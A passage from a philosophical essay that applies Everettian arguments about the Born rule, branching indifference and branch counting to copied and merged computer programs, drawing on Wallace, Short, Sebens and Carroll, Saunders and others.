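Two earlier arguments are similar to this one. Wallace's 2005 paper on branching universes without amplitudes compares a two-stage split with a single three-way split and finds that no strategy satisfies his axioms. Short (2021), in *Probability in many-worlds theories*, proves a similar result about probabilities instead of preferences. In one of his toy theories, there is a whole number of copies of each world, and each world turns into a finite number of new ones. Short requires that probabilities depend only on the present state, that worlds with no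 copies have probability zero, and that probability never flows between worlds that the dynamics leaves unconnected. Suppose there are two worlds, each with probability 1/2 by symmetry, and the second then becomes two. The first has not changed, so its probability should still be 1/2, but there are now three worlds, so by symmetry it should be 1/3, and therefore no rule satisfies all three requirements.

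### Why amplitudes remove the conflict

In the quantum version, Alice's first measurement produces branches 1 and 3, with a weight of 1/2 each. A second measurement with equal weights then splits branch 1 on route A or branch 3 on route B. The final states are

$$A:\quad \tfrac12|1\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\tfrac12|2\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|3\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

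$$B:\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|1\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\tfrac12|2\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\tfrac12|3\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

Branches 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on route A, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on route B. These are different states, so state supervenience doesn't imply that the routes are equally good. The reward has total weight 1/2 on route A and 3/4 on route B, so B is better, as the other axioms also imply.

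Alice can make the routes end in the same state only by changing the first measurement. If branch 1 starts with weight 2/3 on route A and 1/3 on route B, both routes end with three branches of weight 1/3. The axioms then imply that the routes are equally good. On route A, the reward goes to all the branches that came from a branch of weight 2/3. On route B, it goes to a branch of weight 1/3 and half of a branch of weight 2/3, for a total weight of 2/3. The program's routes always end in the same state because the first copying has no weights to adjust.

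A quantity other than amplitude would also help. In another of Short's toy theories, each world has a non-negative amount of some quantity, the amounts add up to one, and a world can divide its amount among its successors in any proportion. The same requirements then imply that a world's probability equals its amount. Ordinary copying has no such quantity for the successors to share.

### What each rule gives up

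The table compares how much the original program values each plan under each rule, counting the reward as 1 and its absence as 0. In the "sliced" row, the operator slices one thick computer instead of loading programs onto new machines.

| Rule | Stop | A | B⁻ | B | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting, total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Copying indifference |
| Equal counting, average | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Diachronic consistency |
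| Inherited weight, even shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | State supervenience |
| Ignoring identical copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | That each instance matters |
| Size weight, computer sliced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Nothing |

A program that counts instances equally can care about either the total or the average utility. If it cares about the total, copying a rewarded instance doubles the value, which violates copying indifference. Caring about the total also requires a fixed zero for utility, which Wallace's theory leaves arbitrary. For example, if going without the reward were worth −1, copying machine 3's instance would lower the total.

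If the program cares about the average, the instances on machines 1 and 3 will each average over their own successors and find Stop and A equally good. But the original program values A at 2/3 and Stop at 1/2, which violates diachronic consistency.

Jones and Müller identify another problem with equal counting. In their second experiment, Freya and another agent, Wigner, go to sleep, and a machine makes many copies of the pair, one pair for each laboratory. Someone tosses a coin in each laboratory and duplicates that laboratory's Freya again if the coin lands heads. About twice as many Freyas therefore wake after heads as after tails. By Elga's principle, Freya's credence in heads should be 2/3, whereas Wigner's should be 1/2. Freya should buy a ticket that costs 66 cents and pays a dollar on heads, and Wigner should refuse it.

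Jones and Müller then assume that if Freya learns before the tosses which laboratory she is in, this information is irrelevant and shouldn't change her credence. This extends the result to a single laboratory with a single coin. If heads would mean 99 Freyas instead of one, she should be 99% confident of heads while Wigner is 50% confident, although both know the same facts about the coin. They conclude that three assumptions cannot all hold: Elga's principle, the assumption about irrelevant information, and the requirement that agents with the same theory and knowledge agree.

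A program that satisfied copying indifference would bet as Wigner does, because being copied after heads would not make it value a reward after heads more. Equal counters can reply that the disagreement between Freya and Wigner is harmless because there are more copies of her to be right. Sebens and Carroll accept this kind of disagreement between a copied program and an engineer. It is still strange that Freya's opinion about a coin depends on what someone will do to her after the toss.

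Inherited weight keeps copying indifference and diachronic consistency but gives the routes different values, 1/2 and 3/4. A program that follows it would give up something to get route B instead of route A, even if no later measurement could show which route the operator had taken. Short describes this way of avoiding the contradiction he derives. Each world passes on its probability in proportion to the copies it produces, so the same state can have many different probability distributions, depending on how it arose. He suggests that if historical information is important, it should be part of the state. For programs, that could mean logging every copying. But once someone deletes the logs, the two routes again end in the same state, and a defender of inherited weight has to say that the route matters even when no trace of it remains.

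Someone who ignores identical copies thinks the reward on machine 2 adds nothing, because machine 1's instance is already having the same experience. They then have no reason to prefer B to B⁻, so the contradiction disappears. For someone who adds up distinct experiences, this solution works only while the two rewarded instances stay identical. If the instances spend their extra hours on different but equally good tasks, copying has increased the number of valuable experiences, and copying indifference fails here too. A program that cares only about its best-off copy avoids this failure, but it ignores how its other copies fare.

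Size weight has the fewest problems when copying adds no new hardware. Suppose a computer is four atomic layers thick and an operator slices it into machines 1 and 3, with two layers each. Slicing machine 1 again leaves machines 1, 2 and 3 with one, one and two layers, whereas slicing machine 3 leaves two, one and one. The thicknesses match Alice's branch weights, and the two final states differ, so there is no conflict. The slicing has to stop at single layers, but a real chip would allow a great many divisions. If the operator instead loads the program onto new machines of equal thickness, both routes end with three equal machines, and size weight faces the same conflict as equal counting.

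### Nothing fixes the shares

Giving up state supervenience does not by itself lead to even shares. Suppose that at each copying, the instance that stays on its machine keeps 0.9 of the parent's weight and the new copy gets 0.1. After the first copying, machine 1 has 0.9 and machine 3 has 0.1. The second copying then gives these weights:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Total with the reward |
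|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Route B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Stop, B⁻ and route A are all worth 0.9, and route B is slightly better. Like even shares, this rule satisfies copying indifference and diachronic consistency, and every instance matters. The same is true of any other fixed division, as long as both shares are positive. Physics can't be used to choose between them. Jones and Müller point out that if Freya is about to wake in two rooms, any private probability of seeing the green one is consistent with everything classical mechanics predicts.

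The natural argument for giving copies equal weight is symmetry, and Short gives a precise version of it. Applied to programs, this version works only if there is a spare machine.

1. The operator moves the instance on machine 1 to the spare machine.
2. The operator moves the instance on machine 2 to machine 1.
3. The operator moves the instance on the spare machine to machine 2.

Each move transfers one running instance to an empty machine, so the instance's weight must move with it. By the end, machines 1 and 2 have exchanged weights, but the overall state is the same as before. If weight depends only on the present state, the two weights must have been equal.

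This argument supports even shares after the first copying, but it applies equally to any two of the three final machines, so it gives each of the three a weight of 1/3. A defender of inherited weight who accepts it for the first copying has to explain why it fails for the second. Saying that history counts only from the second copying on doesn't help, since the two instances already have different histories after the first. One has stayed on its original machine and the other is new. If history can affect weight, that difference could be a reason for unequal shares after the first copying.

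One could also assign weights by decree. In Kent's *One world versus many* (2009), technologically advanced beings simulate a universe whose inhabitants can press a red button. The beings then delete that universe and start an unknown number of successors for each possible outcome. They write a number inconspicuously into every universe. If the original universe has the number x, the numbers in the successors with a given outcome add up to a fixed fraction of x. The inhabitants would like to value each successor equally but do not know how many there are. If they want to give each universe a measure of importance that keeps an outcome's importance independent of how many successors have it, they can only use the numbers.

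Kent denies that agents are rationally required to give weight to numbers written in the sky. The numbers follow convenient bookkeeping rules, but nothing makes them a measure of importance. Kent uses this example against Wallace, who can reply that amplitudes have a much larger role in physics than such numbers do. Shares assigned to copies have no such role, whether they are 0.9 and 0.1 or one half each.

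### Two derivations from refinement

Some recent derivations of the Born rule don't rely on rational preferences. They instead require weights to stay consistent as records of outcomes become more detailed, which makes it easy to see what copying lacks.

Lela (2026), in *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight on Robust Record*, considers stable records such as Alice's reading of "up". The weight of a record has to equal the sum of the weights of the more detailed records that divide it. Records that could divide in the same ways must have the same weight, and there must be enough possible divisions. Under these conditions, the weight depends only on the size r of the record's amplitude. Suppose a record whose amplitude has size r divides into two records whose amplitudes have sizes a and b. If g gives the weight for each size, then

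$$g(r)=g(a)+g(b)\quad\text{whenever}\quad r^2=a^2+b^2$$

and the only non-negative solutions are multiples of r². Lela presents this as a conditional theorem, which assumes the mathematical setting of quantum mechanics.

Under the same conditions, all copies on identical machines must have the same weight g, because any instance can divide into two, and each successor can divide in all the same ways as its parent. But a parent's weight must also equal the sum of its two successors' weights, so g = g + g, and every weight is zero. This is another form of the contradiction between the two routes. For a computer that an operator slices, the possible divisions depend on its thickness t, and the equation becomes g(t₁ + t₂) = g(t₁) + g(t₂). The non-negative solutions are multiples of t, which is size weight.

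*Borns Rule from Reversible Evolution and Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes two ways quantum alternatives combine. While evolution is reversible, their amplitudes add. When records form, each new record refines the one before, and the alternatives combine by multiplication. Inherited weights also multiply down a line of copies. Two even shares give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and uneven shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But multiplication works for any shares, and copies have no amplitudes whose addition could single out one set.

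### Is there a reason to be indifferent to copying?

If one of the principles has to be dropped, it matters how well each is supported. In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Wilson (2013) examines the case for branching indifference, which he regards as the most problematic premise of Wallace's proof.

Wallace argues that nobcould act on a preference about the amount of branching, because branching is constant and uncontrollable. Wilson replies that this argument also has to assume that no available act causes more branching than any other. That might be false, because chaotic processes are a major source of branching and our choices may affect how many of them occur. The assumption is certainly false for programs, because an operator decides how many copies to make. Wallace's other defence is that branches have no definite number, but this is much harder to maintain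 about programs on separate machines.

Wilson also raises what he calls the "ethical objection". He imagines God offering to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe. We could never interact with them, but many theories of population ethics imply that we have reason to accept the offer if the inhabitants would be reasonably happy. Wilson asks why an Everettian should care about duplicates in her own world but not about those on other branches.

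Wilson answers by treating each branch as a separate possible world, with only one's own being actual. Splitting an outcome further then adds ways for it to come about, without affecting whether it actually does. He quotes an earlier argument of Wallace's with the same structure. Suppose someone hides a randomiser in a measuring device, so that a result of heads also produces a number between one and a million. An agent who feels uncertain about the result will treat the number as one more thing she doesn't know, and if she doesn't care about it, it won't affect her bets.

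Many Everettians would reject this account of what is actual. Even if it succeeds, Wilson accepts that it does not extend to God's offer, because the copied solar systems would be part of the actual world. The instances of a copied program likewise all exist in one world, so a second rewarded instance is another actual beneficiary, not another way for the first to get its reward.

None of these defences of branching indifference supports copying indifference, so I think copying indifference is easier to give up than state supervenience. A program may still be indifferent to copying, as Armstrong's messenger might be once the general has his message, but a program that prefers two rewarded instances to one is not making a mistake.

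## Must an agent's preferences stay consistent through copying?

The case against counting relies heavily on diachronic consistency, the axiom that an agent prefers now what all its successors will prefer later. Wallace defends the axiom by pointing out that quantum branching never stops. That defence doesn't obviously apply to a program that someone copies only occasionally.

### Callous but not irrational

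Ordinary people's preferences sometimes conflict over time. In one of Wallace's examples, a man tells his friend not to let him order another glass of wine after his second. Wallace says we don't usually regard such situations as rational, and we treat them as conflicts in which an earlier self keeps a later one from what he wants. Such conflicts are also exceptions. Even in this example, the man's plan works only if his friend still intends to keep her promise to stop him an hour later, and he expects to be glad of it in the morning.

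In Wallace's view, an agent who accepts a conflict of interest between his selves before and after branching no longer sees them as the same person. Someone could do that once, for example by making a copy of himself, sending it to do a dangerous or disagreeable task, and taking steps to stop it from shirking. Wallace calls this arguably callous but not irrational. But an Everettian agent branches at least trillions of times a second, and agency would be impossible if each branching brought such a conflict.

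Wallace's 2005 paper on branching universes also considers a completely selfish gambler who might accept a bet that kills him instantly and painlessly on every branch where he loses, because all his remaining successors will be winners. Wallace doubts this reasoning, but he argues that even if it is sound, it threatens the usual rules of choice only in that peculiar situation, not more widely.

In a footnote to his 2009 proof, Wallace notes that a copy can act on the original, whereas a successor on one branch cannot act on a successor on another. Suppose a program makes a copy to do ten hours of dull work and send back the results. The copy would rather shirk, but the original wants the results. Diachronic consistency applies only if some successors prefer one plan and the others agree or don't care. Here the two successors disagree, so it doesn't tell the program what to prefer. Successors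 on different branches can't benefit from each other's work, so if each cares only about its own branch, the others won't object when one wants to shirk.

A program that operators copy constantly is closer to Wallace's Everettian agent. Suppose an operator copies every running instance once a minute, and each instance plans for its new copy to do the dull work. After ten minutes there are 1,024 instances, all but one of which began as a copy. If copies refuse work they would not have chosen for themselves, no plan that relies on them will last more than a minute. The program would have to spend much of its effort enforcing its plans.

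A program that is constantly copied can still avoid such conflict if the copying schedule is fixed and it cares equally about every instance that will be running at the end. In the two-stage copying, it then gives the instance on machine 1 a weight of 1/3 from the start, and the instance on machine 2, which will be copied again, a weight of 2/3. If both instances prefer one plan to another, that plan also has the higher weighted average for the original program.

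A program's preferences can conflict with those of its successors when a choice affects how many copies there will be. A program that cares about average reward wants its fortunate successors to duplicate themselves, but successors that also care about averages would gain nothing by it. If instances could copy themselves at will, this conflict would be about as constant as the one Wallace fears. A program could avoid it by caring about total reward or by using inherited weight, so the need for stable preferences rules out averaging but not every form of equal counting.

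### Two sets of losing bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that guarantee a loss when combined. Sebens and Carroll describe one, taken from a 2011 paper by Peterson, that works against a branch counter in Once-or-Twice. After Alice's device has measured her particle, but before Bob's has measured his, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays $15 if the result was down and costs her $15 if it was up. She counts two branches, so the bet looks fair. After Bob's measurement, the bookmaker offers a second bet, which pays $10 if Alice's result was up and costs $20 if it was down. She now counts two up branches and one down branch, so this bet is worth

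$$\tfrac23\times 10-\tfrac13\times 20=0$$

and also looks fair. But if she accepts both, she loses $5 on every branch. Someone who follows the Born rule still gives each result 1/2 after Bob's measurement, values the second bet at −$5 and refuses it.

Sebens and Carroll also reject branch counting, but they think this objection proves too much. They construct a similar pair of bets for Dr. Evil. Before the philosophers duplicate him, he accepts a bet that will later pay Dr. Evil $100 and cost Dup $300. Dup doesn't exist yet, so Dr. Evil is certain that he isn't Dup and expects to gain $100. Soon after the duplication, a second bet pays Dup $200 and costs Dr. Evil $200. He now gives each identity a credence of 1/2, in line with Elga's principle, and considers the bet fair.

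| Who collects | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, on either up branch | −$15 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Alice, on the down branch | +$15 | −$20 | −$5 |
| Dr. Evil | +$100 | −$200 | −$100 |
| Dup | −$300 | +$200 | −$100 |

They argue that anyone who accepts Elga's principle in the case it was designed for already has to deny that such a loss shows irrationality, so Alice's bets add no new difficulty. They also answer the complaint that her credence in "up" rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although no down result has become an up. Her credences are consistent at any one time, because after Bob's measurement she gives 2/3 both to the result being up now and to its having been up earlier. The sum rule of probability constrains credences held at one time, and a branch counter can reject it as a rule for how credences should change over time.

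Dr. Evil's first bet is attractive only because he ignores Dup's $300 loss. If he cared equally about both men who will remember being him, he would value the bet at (100 − 300)/2 = −$100 and refuse it. No pair of bets could then make both men lose money overall. If he cares equally about both men before the duplication, he accepts only bets whose two payoffs add up to at least zero, and the same is true afterwards if he has equal credence in being either man. The combined payoffs of the two bets therefore also add up to at least zero, so the men can't both lose.

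Dr. Evil therefore loses because his concern shifts from the man on the moon to himself, whoever he is. He is like someone who signs a contract at a stranger's expense and later learns that he may be the stranger. This looks callous and unlucky, and Sebens and Carroll can reasonably deny that it is irrational. Wallace could agree, since he says the same about isolated copying. But Dr. Evil's case is a weak precedent for Alice, who has successors on all three branches and no comparable reason to ignore any of them beforehand.

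In Sebens and Carroll's other comparison, which is closer, Alice divides like an amoeba in the same pattern, with one person becoming two and then three. They consider equal credences and the matching bets reasonable there. A program that an operator copies twice has the same history. Between the copyings, its credence for machine 1 is 1/2, so it accepts a bet that pays machine 1's instance $15 and costs machine 2's instance and any copy made from it $15 each. After the second copying, it accepts a bet that costs machine 1's instance $20 and pays the other two $10 each, so the two bets together leave every instance $5 poorer.

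A program that cares about the total avoids this. It knows, when the bookmaker offers the first bet, that two instances will have to pay if it is on machine 2, so it values the bet at

$$\tfrac12\times 15+\tfrac12\times(-15-15)=-7.5$$

and refuses. The loss is especially clear if all three instances share one bank account, as copies in the same world can. The first bet then takes $15 out of the account for certain. So these bets exploit the combination of equal credences with indifference to how many copies will bear a loss, and a program can keep the credences if it gives up the indifference.

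Sebens and Carroll also need a principle that connects earlier preferences with later ones. Before either measurement, Alice can pay $20 for a bet that returns $50 if her particle is down. They argue that she should accept because her successors, before they look, will all value the bet at $5 and wish she had taken it. They admit that they haven't stated the required principle precisely, and they reject Wallace's because it implies that Dr. Evil is irrational. They also admit that the argument fails if the successors care about the average wealth of all the successors. Then the bet is worth $5 while there are two successors, but (30 − 20 − 20)/3, or about −$3.33, once there are three.

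Sebens and Carroll accept that constant shifts in credence would make deliberate action nearly impossible for a branch counter, and they call this one of the dangers of living in a "wildly branching multiverse". Their reply is coherent, but they concede Wallace's main point about ubiquitous branching.

### Copies that merge

Wallace excludes acts that merge branches, because no agent inside one branch could perform them. Merging instances of a program is much easier. One method compares two memories bit by bit, keeps the result if they match, and deletes the whole program if they don't. Jones and Müller estimate that duplicating and merging a simulated human mind, or running about ten copies in parallel, would slow an ordinary computer by a factor of not much more than a hundred.

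In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) uses merging to test the idea that more copies mean more experience. A program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning and suspends itself before the draw. If it wins, its computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, then merges them and restarts the merged program. If it loses, it wakes up as usual. The winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ but briefly contains 10¹² instances. If each instance counts in full, the winners have a combined weight of 1,000 against about 1 for the loser, so the program should apparently expect to wake up a winner.

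Suppose the program wakes on schedule but doesn't read the result until later. The rules assign these credences to having won:

| Rule | While the copies run | After they merge |
|---|---|---|
| Sebens and Carroll's combined rule | about 0.999 | one in a billion |
| Inherited weight | one in a billion | one in a billion |
| Size weight, with each copy on its own machine | about 0.999 | one in a billion, if one machine remains in use |
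| Ignoring identical copies, with branch weight for the lottery | one in a billion | one in a billion |

Bostrom's answer, when Yudkowsky put the problem to him, was that the program should anticipate having won after five seconds and having lost after fifteen. The combined rule agrees. But a program that has won after five seconds will certainly still have won ten seconds later, so the usual rule for combining probabilities gives

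$$P(\text{won at 15 s})=0.999\times 1+0.001\times 0=0.999$$

and not one in a billion. Yudkowsky is reluctant to give up that rule. He is equally reluctant to accept that a program could steer its future into a winning branch by briefly buying extra computing power, or to say that he has no more reason to anticipate being himself in five seconds than being Britney Spears.

Ignoring identical copies removes the problem only while the copies stay identical. The computer could show each winner a slightly different scene, erase the memory of what differed, and then merge them all. Someone who counts distinct experiences would count a trillion of them for those ten seconds.

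One reader of *The Anthropic Trilemma* proposed treating the merger of N people as the destruction of N − 1 of them. That restores the usual arithmetic, since the winners' weight falls from 1,000 back to 10⁻⁹. But it also means that a program that has just woken up and doesn't know the result has a 99.9% chance of being destroyed within ten seconds. Yet no instance would notice anything wrong, and the merged program would have all their shared memories.

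Another reader argued that an organism that routinely split, merged and played lotteries would price side bets at the standard odds. Whether that is right depends on when the bets pay out. Suppose each instance can buy a ticket, before it reads the result, that returns a dollar if the program has won. If the money goes into a single account after the merger, the ticket is worth a billionth of a dollar. If each winner can spend its own dollar during the ten seconds, and the program cares about the total, the ticket is worth about 99.9 cents. Each instance's credence that the program has won is 0.999 in both cases, so a program that bets on its credence without considering who will collect will lose money in branches that carry nearly all of the weight.

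Yudkowsky notices that quantum measure would avoid the problem. If a quantum computer split a program into a trillion parts of a superposition and then recombined them, their total weight would stay the same. Inherited weight copies this behaviour, but for ordinary programs it gives an odd result when different lines of descent merge. In the two-stage copying, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If an operator merges machine 2's instance with machine 3's, the two remaining instances have 1/2 each. If the operator merges machine 1's instance with machine 2's, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Yet both cases may end with two identical machines running the same program and no trace of which merger took place. Equal counting gives 1/2 each in both cases, but then a merger changes the weight of an instance that took no part in it, as when machine 1's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in the first case.

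In the simpler experiment by Jones and Müller, two Freyas wake in rooms of different colours, forget what they saw and merge. Equal counting and equal inherited shares both give each colour a probability of 1/2 beforehand. Jones and Müller object that there is no single answer to which colour Freya saw, since the merged Freya is continuous with both women who woke. Someone outside the laboratory who assumed that she passed through just one room would be assigning probabilities to a variable that doesn't exist. Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* calls cases like this "private experiments", because only the participant could check a prediction about what she will see. In this case even Freya can't check it later, because her memory of the colour is erased.

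Merging can also reduce conflict. If the copy that does ten hours of dull work will merge with the original afterwards, both instances have the same successor, and that successor will have the results. A copy that cares enough about its future then has a reason to finish the job, because it is working partly for itself. It would not have this reason if the operator were going to delete it. The copy may still resent having to do the work.

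### Choosing a policy before the copying

Sebens and Carroll point out that Alice would presumably refuse her two bets if the bookmaker offered them together before the branching. This suggests the remedy of choosing a whole policy in advance and sticking to it. If Alice gives the up result a fixed weight u in all her planning, she should accept the first bet only if u is at most 1/2 and the second only if u is at least 2/3, so no value of u lets her accept both. Similarly, if Dr. Evil gives Dup a fixed weight v, he should accept his first bet only if v is at most 1/4 and his second only if v is at least 1/2.

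Fixing the weights therefore prevents the bets from making every successor poorer, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. Setting u to either 1/2, which matches the Born rule, or 2/3, which matches a count of the final branches, avoids the loss.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raises the same difficulty in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*. The theory selects policies without using anticipation, yet many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. Dai asks whether someone who faces torture in an hour should first make as many copies of themselves as possible, none of whom will be tortured, so that they anticipate less of it. Suppose a software agent makes ten copies in sequence, all from the instance that will be tortured. That instance's share falls to 1/11 under equal counting, and to 1/1,024 under inherited weight if each copying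 splits the weight evenly. If the agent cares about total suffering, the copies don't help. The agent has to decide which of these matters before it can choose a policy. Twelve years after the original discussion, Dai knew of no significant progress on the problem.

A comment on *On the Anthropic Trilemma* argues that only a decision theory can constrain beliefs about which instance one is, because without a decision theory those beliefs needn't affect anything one does. That fits the lottery tickets, whose value depended on who would collect the money and when. But the argument makes the choice of caring weights more important, since credences can no longer supply them.

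A program also has to follow its policy when doing so becomes unpleasant. An operator can build the policy into the code so that every copy has it. But if Dr. Evil commits himself to taking only the first bet, Dup inherits a commitment to pay $300 for Dr. Evil's gain of $100, and will want to escape it as soon as he learns who he is. If Dup is forced to pay, Dr. Evil comes out ahead, but the bookmaker still takes $200 from the pair, the same amount as when they accept both bets. The two men also remain as much in conflict as Wallace's drinker and the friend who won't let him order.

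## Is the number of copies better defined than the number of branches?

Another of Wallace's arguments against branch counting doesn't depend on how an agent's preferences change over time. He holds that there is no such thing as the number of branches, so nobody could count them or sensibly care how many there are. If he is right, this both defeats branch counting and supports branching indifference. Whether the argument applies to copied programs depends on whether the number of instances is any better defined.

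### Why decoherence fixes no number

Physicists find branches in a quantum state by dividing the possible positions of large objects into cells, whose size they choose. A history lists the cells that an object occupies at successive times, and a set of histories can serve as branches if they hardly interfere with one another. According to Mandolesi's *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, the cells must be large compared with the distance over which interference persists, but small enough for the precision required. Many sizes meet both conditions. In a passage that Khawaja quotes, Wallace adds that finer division eventually brings the interference back, but at no precise point. So there is no finest set of branches to count.

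The timing of a split is no more definite. Chua and Chen (2023) explain in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* that the overlap between the environment states for two different outcomes shrinks exponentially. After one decoherence time, the overlap is about 37% of what it was. After ten, it is below 0.01%, but it never reaches zero, so there is no exact moment when one branch becomes two.

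Branching also happens outside experiments. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, points out that when molecules collide, they end up in superpositions of bouncing off and passing through, which quickly decohere. Counting every part of the state with any amplitude doesn't give a useful count either, because a wave that starts in one region has some tiny amplitude everywhere an instant later, so every cell would contain a branch.

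The total weight of an outcome hardly depends on these choices. Suppose Alice's particle has weight 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. If the result is down, her detector sounds a buzzer that shakes a nearby grain of dust. If it is up, a lamp comes on and warms the air around a second grain. The table gives made-up but possible counts for three ways of dividing the state.

| What distinguishes the branches | Up branches | Down branches | Up's share of the count | Up's weight |
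|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's reading | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| The reading and the cell of the first grain | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| The reading and the cells of both grains | 12 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the two up branches might have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, which still add up to 0.9. The sum could be wrong only by the size of the cross term between them, which is at most

$$2\sqrt{0.5\times 0.4}\;\varepsilon\approx 0.9\,\varepsilon$$

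where ε is their remaining overlap. With an overlap of one in a million, the error is less than one in a million. Sebens and Carroll accordingly say that an outcome's total weight is well defined, though not to arbitrary precision, whereas the number of branches may not be defined at all.

### Vague numbers and conventional ones

Khawaja accepts that the number of branches is vague but denies that this makes counting incoherent. Physicists rely on the chances in statistical mechanics, though these may be vague as well. These chances depend on the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and "very low" has no sharp boundary.

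Khawaja suggests two ways for a branch counter to handle the lack of a definite number of branches. One is to adopt a range of credences. If the table listed all the acceptable ways of dividing the state, Alice's credence in up would be the range from 1/3 to 3/4. The other uses supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. No exact credence is then definitely right, but it is definitely true that Alice should not follow the Born rule in general, because the counts don't depend on the amplitudes, however the state is divided. If she prepared her particle with a weight of 0.5 for up, every count in the table would stay the same.

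Sebens and Carroll argue, more modestly, that a rule that is hard to apply in some cases may still be correct where its result is clear. They therefore assess branch counting in idealised cases such as Once-or-Twice, where they stipulate three branches, and reject it there for other reasons.

The comparison with statistical mechanics is not very close. Moving the boundary of "very low entropy" slightly makes almost no difference to the chance that an ice cube will melt in a warm room. But changing the size of the cells used to count branches can more than double the share of branches in which the result is up, and decoherence sets no obvious limit on how far that share can move. A credence that could take most values between 0 and 1 would be little use to someone deciding whether to bet.

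"Vague" may be the wrong word for the number of branches. Glick and Le Bihan, in *Metaphysical Indeterminacy in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, compare this number to the absolute value of an electric potential. A physicist can put zero volts wherever it is convenient, since only differences in potential have physical effects. They argue that a number that depends on such a choice belongs to our description of the world and not to the world itself. The comparison isn't perfect, because the range of acceptable cell sizes is itself vague, but they treat the edges of that range as another convention.

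If they are right, assigning credences to different branch numbers makes no more sense than assigning them to different views about where zero volts really is. To defend counting, Khawaja would have to show that some ways of dividing the state mark real boundaries between Alice's successors, while others are merely convenient.

Mallah agrees that decoherence is too continuous and imprecise to define a number of branches, but rejects Wallace's inference from this. If probability had to be proportional to the number of branches, and there were no such number, it would follow that many-worlds gives no probabilities, not that its probabilities obey the Born rule. Rules that don't involve counting branches, such as Albert's fatness rule, would still be available. There may also be something else to count, such as computations.

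Mallah's point is a good objection to any argument that reaches the Born rule only by eliminating branch counting. Wallace's 2009 proof also uses diachronic consistency to exclude the fatness rule, and it uses the lack of a definite number of branches only to defend branching indifference. But the objection still weakens that defence, because an agent who thinks the number of her successors matters, and then learns that there is no such number, need not become indifferent. She might conclude instead that she has no rational way to choose.

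### Branches of equal amplitude

Saunders sees a difficulty in Wallace's position. Everettians say there are vast numbers of worlds, which is odd if the number of worlds makes no sense. Saunders proposes a way of counting that gives definite ratios without a definite total.

His model is a method that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in the 1870s. Boltzmann wanted to compare how many microscopic arrangements of a gas fit different large-scale conditions. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so infinitely many arrangements fit each condition. He therefore divided the space of possible positions and velocities into cells of equal volume and counted the cells. Smaller cells raise all the counts by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same apart from rounding.

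Saunders does the same with amplitude. He chooses a small amplitude τ, groups histories so that each group has an amplitude of size τ, and counts the groups as branches. Each has weight τ², so an outcome of weight w contains about w/τ² of them, and

$$\frac{N_{\text{up}}}{N_{\text{down}}}\approx\frac{w_{\text{up}}}{w_{\text{down}}}$$

as the Born rule requires. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, setting τ to 0.1 gives 90 up branches and 10 down branches, while setting it to 0.01 gives 9,000 and 1,000. Rounding matters little. If the weights are 0.904 and 0.096, the larger τ gives 90 and 9 with a little left over, and up's share of the count is 0.909 instead of 0.904. The smaller τ gives 9,040 and 960, which is exact. Very small groups would interfere with one another, so τ can't shrink indefinitely at any given time, but Saunders notes that longer histories permit smaller values.

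Saunders's main objection to ordinary counting is that it makes probability jump. Suppose an experimenter slowly turns the device that prepares the particle, so that the weight of down falls towards zero. The counts in the table would not change until the weight reached exactly zero, when every down branch would vanish at once. Since nobody can align real equipment perfectly, the weight is never exactly zero, so in practice the ordinary count never depends on the prepared state. With equal-amplitude branches and τ at 0.01, the number of down branches instead falls smoothly, from 1,000 to 100 as the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

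Khawaja regards reconciling counting with the Born rule as the best strategy for Everettians, but thinks Saunders's attempt conflicts with decoherence. Decoherence already defines a branch as a part of the state whose interference with the rest is below some threshold. No single threshold produces groups of equal amplitude, so Saunders must either change what "branch" means or add a new law that ties the number of branches to their amplitudes. Khawaja also sees nothing wrong with the jump. The Schrödinger equation needs continuity, but a rule for setting credences plays no part in that equation. An arbitrarily small change can also turn a state with a definite energy into one without, and nobody thinks this makes the distinction suspect.

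Saunders can answer the charge of conflict, because decoherence allows many ways of dividing the state, including into groups of equal amplitude if they are large enough not to interfere. But that doesn't make them the correct groups. Branches of equal amplitude have equal weight, so his method amounts to measuring weight in small units and can't provide independent evidence that weight is what matters. Saunders concedes that there is some merit to the complaint that his rule assumes equal-amplitude branches are equally probable. To justify treating them that way, he appeals to Deutsch's symmetry argument.

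Saunders's method gives branching indifference a new defence that doesn't require the number of branches to be meaningless. Suppose Alice's up branch has weight 1/2, which makes 5,000 branches when τ is 0.01. If her successor makes a further measurement with two equally weighted results, it sorts these branches into two groups of 2,500 without changing the total. Saunders asks why anyone should care how the same branches are grouped if they all contain the same reward. Copying a program onto a new machine is different because it increases the number of machines running the program.

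### Two circuits joined and separated

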